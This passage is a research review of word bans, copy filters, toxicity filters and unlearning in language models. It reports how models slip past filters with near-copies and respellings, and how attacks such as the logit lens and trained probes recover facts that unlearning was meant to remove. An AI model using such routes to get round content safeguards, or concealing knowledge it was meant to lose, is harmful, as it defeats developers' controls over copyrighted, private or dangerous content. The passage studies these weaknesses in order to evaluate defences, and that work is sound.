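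With 8,000 patterns, ordinary token bans lowered the stories' score to 28 and filled the text with repetition, spelling errors and incoherent passages. Paech and colleagues consider the method unusable even at 2,000 patterns. Backtracking suppressed every banned pattern at all three list lengths, and its stories scored slightly higher than the unrestricted model's. The damage evidently came from blocking tokens that also occur in other words, since stories could avoid all 8,000 patterns and still be good.

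Because backtracking is slow, Paech and colleagues also trained the bans into the weights. Their method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), builds training examples from the places where backtracking rejected a token. If the model had started to write "Elara" after "Once upon a time, Princess", the example contains the text up to that point, the rejected token, and a set of acceptable tokens such as "Nadia" and "Freya". Training raises the logits of the acceptable tokens above that of the rejected one until they lead by a fixed margin, and it penalises changes to all other logits. For comparison, the researchers also used the same data with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method for training a model to prefer one response to another.

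| | 2,000 patterns | 4,000 patterns | 8,000 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTPO: patterns suppressed | 92% | 90% | 83% |
| FTPO: writing quality | 68.9 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| DPO: patterns suppressed | 82% | 81% | 81% |
| DPO: writing quality | 63.0 | 58.2 | 54.6 |

The training changed Gemma's last five layers and its output layer. Llama-3.3-70B tended to become repetitive under this kind of training, so Paech and colleagues changed only its output layer. With a list of 1,000 patterns, suppression in Llama reached just 66%.

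These percentages are based on counts of strings. A story whose princess is called Freya instead of Elara passes the test completely, which is appropriate because the researchers only wanted a different name. The same result would mean little if the aim were to keep a subject out of the text. The researchers' software can run a second analysis to find phrases that become overused once the first set is banned, so they evidently expected some clichés to be replaced by others.

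They also tested whether a model could still use a banned phrase when it had to, by asking for a short story that contained the phrase exactly three times. With backtracking at a moderate strength of 0.4, the program suppressed 90% of the banned patterns in ordinary stories but allowed all of them when the user asked for them. This is ideal for a writing tool, but it would be a failure for a developer who wants to keep dangerous content out of a model's answers, since a user could get the content by asking for it.

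### Banned words in translation

Translation shows more clearly what happens to the meaning, because the source sentence fixes what the output should say. *ParaBank* (Hu, Rudinger and colleagues, 2019) produced paraphrases by translating Czech sentences into English while banning words that appeared in an existing English translation. With "occur" banned, "How often do earthquakes occur?" became "How often are earthquakes happening?", and with "misconceptions" banned, the model wrote "three false ideas" instead.

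People then rated how close the results were in meaning to the existing translation. The average score was 79.6 without any ban, 76.1 with one word banned, and 66.7 with three banned. In sentences of length five, where three words make up most of the content, the score fell from 76.6 to 59.9. So the model usually found a good substitute for a single word but had more trouble replacing several at once. The banned words were relatively common and included prepositions, and the model could still use their other inflections. Banning a rarer word in all its forms might well lower the score more.

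Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023), in *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*, studied how models evade such bans. They translated from English into Czech, a language with many endings for each noun and verb. After a first translation, they banned every word in it that did not appear in a human reference translation, then had the model translate the sentence again. In the version they analysed most closely, the model received the list of banned words as part of its input and had been trained to avoid them, but it could still produce them.

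In the second translation, 9% of the banned words appeared again in the same form. When Jon and colleagues compared dictionary forms instead, the figure was 34%. Another quarter of the banned words had come back with a different ending, as when "tvrdil" ("claimed") returned as "tvrdí" ("claims"). A test that only searched for the banned strings would have put the success rate at 91%, but the model avoided only about two thirds of the words. The comparison is slightly imprecise because the program that finds dictionary forms sometimes gives different results for the same word.

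Jon and colleagues then trained a model on lists of stems to try to teach it to avoid every form of a word. The gap between the percentages of exact forms and dictionary forms it repeated shrank from 25 to 17 points, which they report as a partial success. But both percentages rose, to 22% for exact forms and 39% for dictionary forms. The translations also got worse, with their BLEU score, which measures overlap with the reference translation, falling from 38.5 to 36.9. Both scores are well above the 30.9 of the model without bans, as expected, because the researchers had used the reference to choose the words to ban.

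Another of their experiments gives an idea of how many words in a sentence have a ready substitute. They banned every word of the first translation except punctuation and common function words, and compared the results with up to 1,000 human translations per sentence. They enforced the ban by lowering the banned words' scores as the model wrote. With a light penalty, 27% of the banned words disappeared, and BLEU fell only from 46.5 to 46.0. With a heavier penalty, 70% disappeared, but BLEU fell to 26.8. Some of the words that disappeared may only have been replaced by the same word with a different ending.

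### What models write instead

The remaining evidence comes from developers who banned a word and posted the results. In a 2024 thread on OpenAI's user forum, xiao.lu reported that a ban on "online" made the model write about "an онлайн chat", using the Russian spelling of the word. The language varied from run to run, and a ban on "free" sometimes produced Chinese. Telling the model to answer only in English did not help. Another user got the Korean, Chinese and Spanish words for "experience". Both users said they had seen this only in GPT-4o mini, the smallest model they were using.

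In the same thread, a third user banned the two tokens for "Hello World" and asked GPT-4o to say the phrase. The model wrote "hello, world!". When the user banned those tokens as well, it wrote "Hello World" with extra spaces, which changed the tokens. In an informal trial of GPT-4 with the word "two" banned, the model wrote "too", "to" and "twp".

A ban can also stop a model from giving the right answer. *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, a post by the makers of the text game AI Dungeon, describes asking GPT-3 for the capital of France after lowering the scores of the tokens for "Paris". GPT-3 replied "France is a country", which is true but does not answer the question. In the trial with "two", a smaller model gave a false answer.

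These are all single cases that people posted because they were striking, so they show what can happen but not how often. The table lists them beside the measured results.

| Substitute | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| another inflection | "tvrdil" becomes "tvrdí" | well measured in Czech by Jon and colleagues, for a model trained to avoid listed words |
| another spelling or other tokens | "diskusi" becomes "diskuzi" (both "discussion") | single examples from Jon and colleagues, and anecdotes |
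| a synonym | "occur" becomes "happening" | similarity of meaning rated by people for Hu and colleagues |
| a description | a Taboo clue | measured by Candussio and colleagues, with small models and few human guesses |
| another language | "online" becomes "онлайн" | 4 of 63 descriptions under a token-level ban in the Taboo study, and anecdotes |
| a false or empty answer | "Paris" becomes "France is a country" | anecdotes |

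None of these studies counted all six kinds of substitute for the same model, so their relative frequencies are unknown. These frequencies probably depend a good deal on the word. "Online" has near-identical equivalents in many languages, which may be why the model switched to Russian so easily. "Occur" has several English synonyms, and a Czech verb has dozens of forms. A name like "Paris" has few alternatives, so a model that can't write it has to describe the city, respell the name or fail to answer.

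## Word filters against copied text and abusive language

If a developer bans the name "Elara", any other name will do. But developers also ban insults and passages from books, and then it matters what the model writes instead, because the replacement can be harmful too. A novelist would still object if a model recited her novel with different commas, and a sentence can stay abusive without its swearword.

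### Blocking runs of ten tokens

Language models memorise parts of their training data and sometimes recite them. The obvious defence is to compare each finished answer with the training data and generate a new one if it matches. *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes two weaknesses of this approach. If a model gives a memorised passage a very high probability, it keeps producing the same passage and the user gets no answer. The check also misses answers that start with copied text but then differ from the original, because the answer as a whole doesn't match.

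Their alternative, memorisation-free decoding, checks each candidate token before the model adds it to the text. A program searches the stored training data for the last nine tokens followed by the candidate. If it finds these ten tokens in a row, it sets the candidate's probability to zero, and the model picks another. The ban depends on the preceding text, so the model can still use the same token elsewhere.

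Looking up every candidate in 800 gigabytes of training text would be slow, so Ippolito and colleagues used a Bloom filter. This is a long row of bits, all zero at first. To store a run of ten tokens, the program puts it through seven hash functions, each of which turns it into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to one. To check a new run, it computes the seven positions for that run. If any of the bits is still zero, the run is definitely not in the filter. If all seven are one, it probably is, although other runs may have set those bits between them. For $N$ runs and a false-alarm rate of $f$, the filter needs

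$$m = \frac{-N \ln f}{(\ln 2)^2}$$

bits. At a rate of 1%, that is about 9.6 bits per run, however long the runs are. The whole filter took up 1.6 gigabytes, and 10,000 checks took a twentieth of a second.

A Bloom filter never misses a run that it contains, so the model cannot copy any of the stored runs. The guarantee covers only those runs, and to save space the researchers stored only runs that occurred at least ten times in the training data. They tested the filter on GPT-Neo, a family of models with public training data. Without the filter, the 6-billion-parameter version reproduced more than 12,000 of the test passages word for word. With the filter it reproduced four, all of which occurred fewer than ten times.

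Some of the blocked runs are ordinary phrases or names. Ippolito and colleagues checked the reference answers of several standard tests against the filter. For summaries of bills in the US Congress, 88.6% of the answers contained at least one blocked run, for instance in the name of a law. For a Russian test the figure was 99.6%, because GPT-Neo's vocabulary comes mostly from English text and splits Russian words into so many tokens that a run of ten can be just a few words.

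### Near-copies that pass the filter

An invented example shows why near-copies can get through. Suppose a filter blocks copied runs of four words, and a model starts to recite the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*. After "It was the", the filter blocks "best", and the model writes "finest". The filter can't act again until the fourth word after "finest", because any run of four that ends sooner includes the changed word. The result might be "It was the finest of times, it seemed the worst of days", which most readers would still recognise.

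To break up copied runs of ten tokens, the filter needs to change only one token in ten, or at most about five in a passage of 50. It changed fewer than five tokens in most of the 6,000 passages that Ippolito and colleagues examined. The filtered text was less like the original than the unfiltered text was, as measured by both BLEU and edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another. But its average BLEU score stayed around 0.6 for all sizes of model, where 1 means identical text. The researchers counted a passage as copied if it scored above 0.75, a deliberately high threshold, and they found recognisable copying in some passages below it. In 0.16% of cases, the filter made the text noticeably more similar to the original.

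The models made many of these changes without being prompted to. They misspelled a word, altered the punctuation or spacing, or wrote "&" for "and". Ippolito and colleagues call this "cheating", but it requires no intention to get around the filter. If a model has memorised a passage, the most likely permitted token is often one that leads to a slightly different version of it. Ippolito and colleagues also found that GitHub's programming assistant Copilot, which had a filter against long matches with public code, sometimes produced near-copies.

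Later work measured near-copying in larger models. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, gave a model 50 tokens of a text and calculated the probability that it would continue with the next 50, either exactly or with at most five token edits. They counted a passage as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1%. With the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, 1,606 passages from *The Great Gatsby* were extractable only if near-copies counted. For 1,289 of these, the exact wording had a probability of zero, because the model could choose only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step and the wording required a token outside that set. In one passage, a version that differed from the book only in a space after a dash had a probability of 77.7%. Exact matching missed far fewer passages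 in the 7-billion-parameter version, where only 76 depended on counting near-copies.

Another of their examples makes it possible to estimate what a filter against exact copies would achieve. For one passage from *Gatsby*, an older Llama model had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact text and at least a 71.6% chance of producing either that or a near-copy. If one struck out only the exact text and rescaled the rest, the chance of a near-copy would be at least

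$$\frac{0.716 - 0.143}{1 - 0.143} \approx 67\%$$

so the ban would hardly reduce the copying. Memorisation-free decoding is much stricter than this. If only a comma has changed in 50 tokens, the passage still contains a run of ten or more copied tokens, and the filter would block it if that run was stored. A near-copy with five edits gets through only if the edits are spread fairly evenly. The comparison is most relevant to filters that look for long exact matches. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a legal paper, makes the related point that a model may have memorised many near-exact variants of a text at once.

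In *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared memorisation-free decoding with other ways to stop a model from reciting news articles. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat on the articles until it memorised them, and stored only these articles in the filter. Their main measure, the win rate, is the probability that a method does better than another randomly chosen method on one article and one of eight similarity measures. They also asked the model about facts in the articles and scored its answers by their overlap with the correct ones.

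| Method | Win rate against copying | Facts from the blocked articles | Facts from other articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 19.6% | 40.5 | 40.6 |
| memorisation-free decoding | 24.8% | 36.2 | 37.9 |
| instruction not to copy | 54.1% | 33.4 | 33.0 |
| unlearning by gradient difference | 64.1% | 16.9 | 16.2 |
| unlearning by preference optimisation | 66.2% | 28.3 | 24.7 |

The filter did well on measures of exact matching but badly on near-duplicates. Wei and colleagues again saw the model add misspellings and extra spaces. The win rate is only a ranking and doesn't show how much copied text remained. It also depends on whether the article is in the model's prompt or its memory. When the article was in the prompt, the filter raised Llama-2-70B-chat's win rate from 15.9% to 62.8%, while an instruction raised it only to 28.4%.

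The filter mostly preserved the model's knowledge of the facts, which is an advantage for copyright. Copyright protects the wording of an article but not the facts in it, so the ideal method would stop the model from reproducing the article without removing its knowledge of the news. Unlearning by gradient difference suppressed much more copying than the filter did, but it lowered the model's score on the facts by more than half, including facts from articles it was not meant to unlearn.

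Matching strings is also an unreliable way to tell which work a passage belongs to. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (*What to Forget in Unlearning?*, 2026) found pieces of the song "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents of one training corpus. They also found its lyrics online in a code file and a restaurant review. About a fifth of The Weeknd's "Red Terror" matched text that was in the corpus before the song came out, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. A filter built from the song's lyrics would therefore block the poem too.

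The same problem affects unlearning. Jha and colleagues used a search for shared words to choose which documents six models should unlearn. On average, the number of passages the models could recite fell by 21.4% for the chosen works and 23.4% for works they were meant to keep. The researchers also cite evidence that models can complete a text word for word even after every exact match is removed from the training data.

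Exact matching is better suited to phone numbers, passwords and account numbers than to prose, because a phone number with one wrong digit is a different number, while a paragraph with a few changed words is still recognisable. The filter has to allow for spaces and hyphens. It also needs its own list of numbers and passwords to block, since a rule that matches ten-token sequences can miss a short number in a new sentence. It does not block anything else the model might reveal about the person they belong to.

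### Swearwords and toxicity scores

Abusive language was an early test for word bans. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) had the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 continue the first halves of 100,000 sentences from the web, 25 times each. Perspective API, a commercial classifier, then estimated the probability that each continuation was toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion.

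They tried two methods that change only the output scores. A word filter blocked any token that would have completed a word on a public list of profanities and slurs. Vocabulary shifting learned a bias for every token from about 150,000 toxic and 150,000 non-toxic documents. For comparison, they also trained GPT-2 further on the non-toxic documents and tested PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the hidden states as the model generates text.

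| Method | Non-toxic prompts: average maximum score | Non-toxic prompts: at least one toxic continuation | Toxic prompts: average maximum score | Toxic prompts: at least one toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.51 | 48% | 0.75 | 88% |
| word filter | 0.48 | 43% | 0.68 | 81% |
| vocabulary shifting | 0.46 | 39% | 0.70 | 80% |
| further training on non-toxic text | 0.37 | 23% | 0.57 | 59% |
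| PPLM | 0.32 | 17% | 0.52 | 49% |

The word filter made little difference. PPLM's figures make it look somewhat better than it was, because it was so slow that the researchers generated only 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25, which gave it fewer chances to produce a toxic one. They also ran it on a larger version of GPT-2. Further training was tested with all 25 continuations and still did much better than either change to the output scores.

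Gehman and colleagues warn that toxicity classifiers like Perspective rely too much on individual words, including swearwords. These classifiers also tend to give higher scores to harmless sentences that mention a minority, such as "I'm a gay man", and to text in African American English. If a classifier's scores depended mainly on swearwords, a word filter would lower them without making the text much less hostile.

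But the classifier can't have been counting only the words on the list, since GPT-2 still wrote at least one toxic continuation for 43% of the non-toxic prompts when the filter blocked every listed word. Some of these continuations may have been abusive in other words, and others may have contained swearwords missing from the list. The scores don't distinguish between the two. The researchers' judgements agreed with the classifier's on 80% of a sample of 100 unfiltered GPT-2 texts, so it captured some of what people mean by toxicity. Measuring how much abuse a word filter removes would require people to rate the filtered text.

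A word list had a much larger effect in a test by Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*. They combined it with their own method, SASA, which first finds a boundary in the hidden states between toxic and non-toxic text. While the model writes, SASA adds a context-dependent bias to each token's logit:

$$z'_i = z_i + \beta\,\pi_i$$

Here $\pi_i$ is larger the further token $i$ would move the hidden state towards the non-toxic side, and $\beta$ sets the strength. Ko and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B on prompts from the 2020 study that had led several models to write toxic text. They again generated 25 continuations for each prompt.

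| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.87 | 97.4% | 5.28 |
| SASA at its highest strength | 0.426 | 44.7% | 7.20 |
| SASA with a list of 403 banned words | 0.178 | 8.0% | 19.66 |

The large effect may be partly due to the kind of toxicity that SASA left behind. On its own, SASA lowered the rate of threats from 0.308 to 0.024 and of attacks on people's identity from 0.249 to 0.017, but it lowered the rate of profanity only from 0.929 to 0.38, and profanity is what word lists remove best. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because Ko and colleagues give no breakdown by type for the combined method. They consider word lists inadequate, since a model can write a prejudiced sentence entirely in neutral words.

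The rise in perplexity suggests that the list also had a drawback. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to another model, here Llama-2-70B. The rise from 7.20 to 19.66 is equivalent to going from about seven equally likely tokens at each step to about 20. Ko and colleagues take this as a sign that the text may be less coherent. But some of the increase could occur without any loss of coherence. One of their prompts stops after "don't give a", where almost any polite continuation is improbable, however well written.

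In *Toxic Subword Pruning for Dialogue Response Generation on Large Language Models*, Lu and Lam (2024) went further and deleted tokens from the model's files. A deleted token has no logit, which avoids the problem with zeroed rows in the output layer. The tokenizer turned their list of 254 words into 404 tokens, some of which also occur in harmless words. They tested the method on NSFW-3B, a model trained to use obscene language, and had GPT-4 score its replies for toxicity. The average score fell from 0.89 to 0.13. But they had told GPT-4 to treat "dirty words" as toxic even when the speaker meant no harm, so removing those words would have lowered the score even if the replies were otherwise just as hostile.

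A slur is offensive in itself, and many readers would rather see a hostile sentence without one. A company that wants its customers never to read a particular slur can reasonably judge a filter by how often the word appears. But that count is weak evidence of whether the model still threatens or belittles people.

### From banned words to instructions in AI Dungeon

*Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias* describes how AI Dungeon, a text game with a story written by a language model, once let players ban words. Some players banned "suddenly" because it often came just before their character's death. The program gave a bias of −100 to each token that spelled the whole word, with or without a capital or a leading space. If a word consisted of several tokens, the program made the first one less likely, and the game's makers accepted that this could also suppress some harmless rare words. They used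 similar lists for a safe mode, with different words for different kinds of play.

The makers have since withdrawn the feature, and AI Dungeon's help page *What happened to Banned Words?* explains why. A ban on "car" could miss the capitalised form but interfere with "cartoon" and "scar". Bans had no effect on some newer models, which did not support logit bias. Players had also often wanted to avoid a subject rather than a word. They had used the feature against clichés, but also to keep witchcraft or sex out of a story, or modern technology out of a historical one. Few of them worked out every token that a subject might involve, and they were frustrated when the subject came up anyway.

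AI Dungeon now recommends written instructions, preferably ones that describe what the story should contain. A player might ask for a historical fantasy with only the tools and settings of the Middle Ages, instead of listing inventions to avoid. According to the help page, naming an unwanted subject can make it harder for the model to leave it out. This fits Rana's finding that an instruction not to use a word sometimes made the word more likely.

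The makers give no figures on how well the instructions work, but in the Taboo experiment a token ban kept individual words out more reliably than an instruction did. The old feature was probably better for players who wanted to avoid a particular word, such as "suddenly", and the new one is probably better for players who want to avoid a whole subject, such as witchcraft.

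## Hidden states of models that avoid a word or a fact

Players of AI Dungeon could keep a word out of a story more easily than a subject. The explanation has to come from the hidden states, from which the model computes its output, because counting words in the output doesn't provide one. A token ban doesn't change the hidden states for a given text, but an instruction or a change to the weights could. Researchers have therefore examined the hidden states of models told to avoid a subject or trained to lose a fact.

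### Two ways to read a hidden state

Researchers train a linear probe to distinguish hidden states from texts about a concept and hidden states from similar texts that don't involve it. For a hidden state $h$ and a concept $c$, it computes

$$f_c(h) = \sigma(w_c^\top h + b_c)$$

where $w_c$ is a learned direction, $b_c$ is a learned constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A probe for violins might give 0.9 after "Stradivari built a" and 0.1 after "The carpenter built a". Researchers then test it on texts that it did not see in training.

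The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own output layer to the hidden state of an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$p^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h^{(\ell)})$$

The logit lens gives the probabilities the model would assign to the next token if it stopped at layer $\ell$. It can show, for example, that "violin" is the top candidate at layer 20 and has disappeared by layer 32. But earlier layers may hold information in a form that the output layer can't convert into token probabilities. A trained probe can detect such information, although it may also detect information that the model never uses.

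### Telling a model not to mention something

Psychologists have known since the 1980s that telling people not to think of a white bear can make the thought more prominent. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, tested for a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B. They chose 17 concept categories, such as weapons, religion and privacy, and wrote 136 prompts that suggest a concept without naming it, for example "Describe an arctic environment." They added an instruction to each prompt that either asked the model to include the concept, banned mentioning it, banned a description of it, or banned something unrelated, such as flowers.

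Their probes correctly classified about 78% to 83% of unseen examples, depending on the text positions probed. The table shows the average probe scores at the layer where the ban made the most difference.

| Positions read | Concept not raised | "Do not mention" the concept | Ban on a description | Request to include the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| words tied to the concept (layer 4) | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
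| average of all positions (layer 1) | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| last position (layer 3) | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

The concept was much easier to read from the hidden states when the prompt banned it than when the prompt never raised it. But these bans were instructions, and an instruction not to mention white bears puts the words "white bear" into the model's input. At the words tied to the concept, the probe already scored 0.80 at layer 0, the input vector before the model has processed anything, so there it was picking up the prompt itself.

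The last position is more informative, because the model predicts the next token from it. The rise at this position peaked in the first few layers and then faded, while a request to include the concept kept the score high through the later layers. Even the early peak may be due to word order, since the ban in the example prompts ends with the concept's name, whereas the request ends with "in the description", which puts the name further from the last position.

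The instruction seemed to work. The model named the concept in 48.3% of its texts when asked to include it and in none when told not to mention it. The more relevant baseline is 10.0%, the share of texts that named the concept when the prompt never raised it. The zero may also be an artefact, since Ramnauth and Scassellati's analysis of the bans excluded texts that named the banned concept. They report on 375 of 408 texts for the direct ban. If the other 33 all named the concept, the true rate was 8.1%, not much below the baseline.

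Ramnauth and Scassellati also measured how close the texts were in meaning to the concept. Banning the concept raised the similarity score by 0.012 ($d = 0.23$) compared with texts from the same prompts without a ban. Models told to avoid self-harm, for instance, often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care. A request to include the concept raised the score by 0.120. But similarity was slightly higher under an unrelated ban than under the direct ban, 0.299 against 0.284. Part of that difference may come from texts under the unrelated ban that named the concept, which Ramnauth and Scassellati did not exclude. Still, the small rise under the direct ban could be an effect of prohibitions in general.

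The ban on a description keeps the concept's name out of the prompt. Instead of using the word "bear", it tells the model not to allude to "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". Averaged over all layers, the probe score in Llama was 0.55 under this ban, 0.14 when the prompt did not raise the concept, and 0.77 when it asked for the concept. The scores had the same order in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT, so the probes do not merely recognise a name. However, a description is another surface form of the concept, and it is still in the input. In Mistral, the score again rose most at layer 0, where a probe can only pick up individual words such as "mammal".

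Testing whether avoiding a concept keeps it active requires banning the concept without mentioning it in the prompt, which a token ban does. If a developer bans " bear" and asks for a description of the Arctic, the ban does not remove any trace of bears that the word "Arctic" leaves in the hidden states, but it also does not add the much stronger trace that an instruction to avoid bears creates.

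Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, report that telling a model not to mention something immediately makes the forbidden concept more accessible, an effect called rebound. Longer or related text after the instruction strengthened the rebound, while repetition helped the model suppress the concept. They traced part of the effect to a few attention heads, which operate in parallel within a layer, that amplified forbidden tokens in the middle layers. Ramnauth and Scassellati also found middle-layer heads that attended more to the concept's words under a ban. But in most layers their probes gave lower scores under a ban than after a request to include the concept, so they do not claim a full white bear effect.

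### Facts edited out of the weights

Changing the weights could remove a fact that the prompt doesn't contain. In 2023, the leading methods for this were ROME, which rewrites one feed-forward matrix, and MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) used these methods to delete single facts from GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. They trained the model to answer "dummy" instead of, for example, "Spain", and checked that the edit worked on the original question.

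They then applied the logit lens to several layers and collected the most probable tokens from each, up to 20 in total. The attack succeeded if the deleted answer was among them. Allowing several guesses is reasonable because an attacker can often try more than once, as with passwords. After deletion with ROME, the attack recovered up to 38% of the facts from one dataset, and 18% with a single guess. After deletion with MEMIT, it recovered 89% of the facts from another dataset. The answer often appeared among the likely tokens in the middle layers but dropped out before the final layer.

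Editing the model to give a specific false answer hid the true one even less well. On the first dataset, the true answer was among the 20 candidates for 99% of the facts edited with ROME. The best defence trained the model to spread its probabilities evenly in the intermediate layers as well as in the output. With ROME, the logit-lens attacks then succeeded at most 2.4% of the time on the first dataset, but rephrasing the question still recovered 28% of the facts. With MEMIT, the logit-lens attacks still succeeded 34% to 39% of the time against the same defence.

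Patil and colleagues tested only facts that GPT-J knew, with single-token answers. For a question with few plausible answers, such as someone's native language, 20 candidates might include the right one even if the model had never learned the fact. Testing a model trained without the facts would have shown how often that happens. Chance is a less likely explanation for the drop from 38% to 2.4%, because the defence changed the intermediate layers but not the questions.

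### Neurons that push an answer down

A fact can survive unlearning because the training adds something that counteracts it. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, measured this with an attribution score. They define a neuron as a single number $h_i$ in one of the model's internal vectors, and its influence on an answer $y$ to a question $x$ as

$$A_i = h_i \, \frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial h_i}$$

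The derivative measures how the probability of the answer responds to a small change in $h_i$. A positive score means the neuron makes the answer more likely, and a negative score means it makes the answer less likely. Suppose one neuron has a score of +0.2 for "violin". Unlearning could reduce that score to zero, or leave that neuron alone and train a second one to score −0.2. The effect on the output might be the same, but in the latter case, disturbing the second neuron could bring the answer back.

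Yang and colleagues made two models with three billion parameters unlearn facts about celebrities. With most of the existing methods they tried, negative influence on the answer grew by more than positive influence shrank. They call the neurons that suppress the answer "spurious unlearning neurons" and found them mainly in the parts of attention that determine which earlier positions a token draws on.

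They also developed SSIUU, a method that penalizes changes in negative influence during unlearning. To test whether facts could return, they retrained the unlearned models on either a tenth of the forget set or 1,000 unrelated instructions. The table gives the highest accuracy the models then reached on forgotten facts outside the retraining data.

| Unlearning method | Llama-3.2, tenth of forget set | Llama-3.2, unrelated instructions | Qwen-2.5, tenth of forget set | Qwen-2.5, unrelated instructions |
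|---|---|---|---|---|
| gradient ascent | 68.4% | 16.7% | 52.6% | 63.6% |
| gradient difference | 48.1% | 33.3% | 27.8% | 23.3% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 14.3% | 42.1% | 23.8% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 13.3% | 4.8% | 13.0% |

Before retraining, accuracy was zero in every case, because Yang and colleagues kept only the questions that the unlearned model got wrong. Each question had three possible answers, so a model that guessed at random after retraining would score about 33%. Most of the figures for unrelated instructions are therefore weak evidence that knowledge came back. The 68.4% and 63.6% for gradient ascent are much harder to explain by guessing.

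Accuracy far below chance suggests that a model still has information about the right answer. Yang and colleagues applied the logit lens to a model unlearned by gradient difference and checked whether it gave the true answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. In roughly the last third of the layers, it did so only about 20% of the time, whereas a model without the knowledge should do so about 50% of the time. Anyone who knew this could pick the answer that the model ranked lower and be right about 80% of the time. After SSIUU, the true answer got the higher probability close to 50% of the time.

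### Recovering whole answers from an unlearned model

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, proved that a model's output can conceal all of the sensitive content in its hidden states. The proof uses the fact that adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose the hidden state contains a direction $v$ to which the output layer responds equally for all tokens, so that $W_U v = \lambda \mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. Moving the hidden state by any amount $a$ in that direction then has no effect on the output:

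$$\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U(h + a v)\bigr) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h + a\lambda \mathbf{1}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h)$$

The value of $a$ could encode whether the right answer is "violin" or "cello", and nobody could tell from the next-token probabilities. If the responses differ from a constant by at most $\varepsilon$, the information that reaches the output is at most proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. The amount of information in the hidden state doesn't depend on the output layer. Information can therefore be hidden in this way, but experiments are needed to determine whether a given unlearning method does this.

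Reisizadeh and colleagues used a more powerful probe. They trained a new output layer on the hidden states of each layer, so that it could write full answers instead of only detecting a concept. When asked in which year Paul O'Grady had hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, a model unlearned with a preference-based method answered 2004, but the probe at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. Across three benchmarks, these probes recovered a good deal of content that no longer appeared in the models' own answers. They extracted more from models unlearned with RMU than from models unlearned with several other methods, although RMU had passed earlier tests with linear probes on hazardous biology.

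A powerful probe can also learn the answers from its own training data. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained their probes on 80% of the forget set and tested them on the remaining 20%. The test questions were new, but they may share names and themes with training questions about the same author or news stories. A comparison with a model that had never seen the forget set would have shown how well the probes could do without that knowledge in the model.

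They then used such probes during unlearning, and trained the model to make even the best available probe fail. On news articles, the resulting model resisted relearning better than models trained with other unlearning methods. After a little training on the forget set, it scored 26.8 for reciting the articles, compared with 39.5 for the next best method. But even before relearning, it scored 40.1 on facts from the articles, down from 63.7 for the original model, so its ordinary answers still revealed much of the content.

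Another recent method tries to detect suppressed knowledge without training a probe. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, compare the hidden state for a question $q_i$ about a concept with the one for a version $a_i$ in which other names replace the identifying ones:

$$\Delta v_i = h(q_i) - h(a_i)$$

The subtraction should cancel the grammar and leave what the model associates with the names. The researchers expected these differences to point in similar directions for a concept the model knows and to scatter for one it doesn't. They call this scattering fragmentation.

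In all ten models tested, the differences were much more scattered for invented authors than for Harry Potter. The average gap was 0.69 on one scale from 0, where all directions agree, to 1, where they are at right angles. Some of this gap may have nothing to do with knowledge. The benchmark has 20 questions per invented author, so the 100 questions used must involve at least five unrelated people, while the Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world.

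Peleg and colleagues then applied five unlearning methods to three models. After gradient ascent, Llama-3-8B no longer reproduced any of the reference answers, but its fragmentation scores were almost the same as before. The relationship between scatter and recovery depended on the attack. More scatter went with less recovery when the attack used examples in the prompt (a correlation of −0.51), and with more recovery when the attack altered the hidden states directly (+0.48, on a different measure of scatter). The attack with examples recovered almost nothing for any of the methods, so the first correlation rests on small differences. A developer could use such a score to decide which models need closer testing, but not to certify that a fact is gone.

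### Separate routes for wording and meaning

These measurements don't explain how a model can lose a particular wording and keep the meaning, but Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a possible mechanism in how models copy text from earlier in a prompt. Researchers already knew of induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy the token that came next. Feucht and colleagues found a second kind, concept induction heads, that copy whole words.

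They identified concept heads using words such as "waxwing", which Llama-2-7B's tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". Each prompt contained a series of random tokens, the word, and then the same series again. At the end of the prompt, where the model should write "w" next, they took one head's output and inserted it into a run on a prompt whose first half contained different tokens. If this made "ax" more likely one step later, the head was probably carrying the whole word. Concept heads tend to attend to the end of the word, while heads that copy single tokens attend to the next token to be copied.

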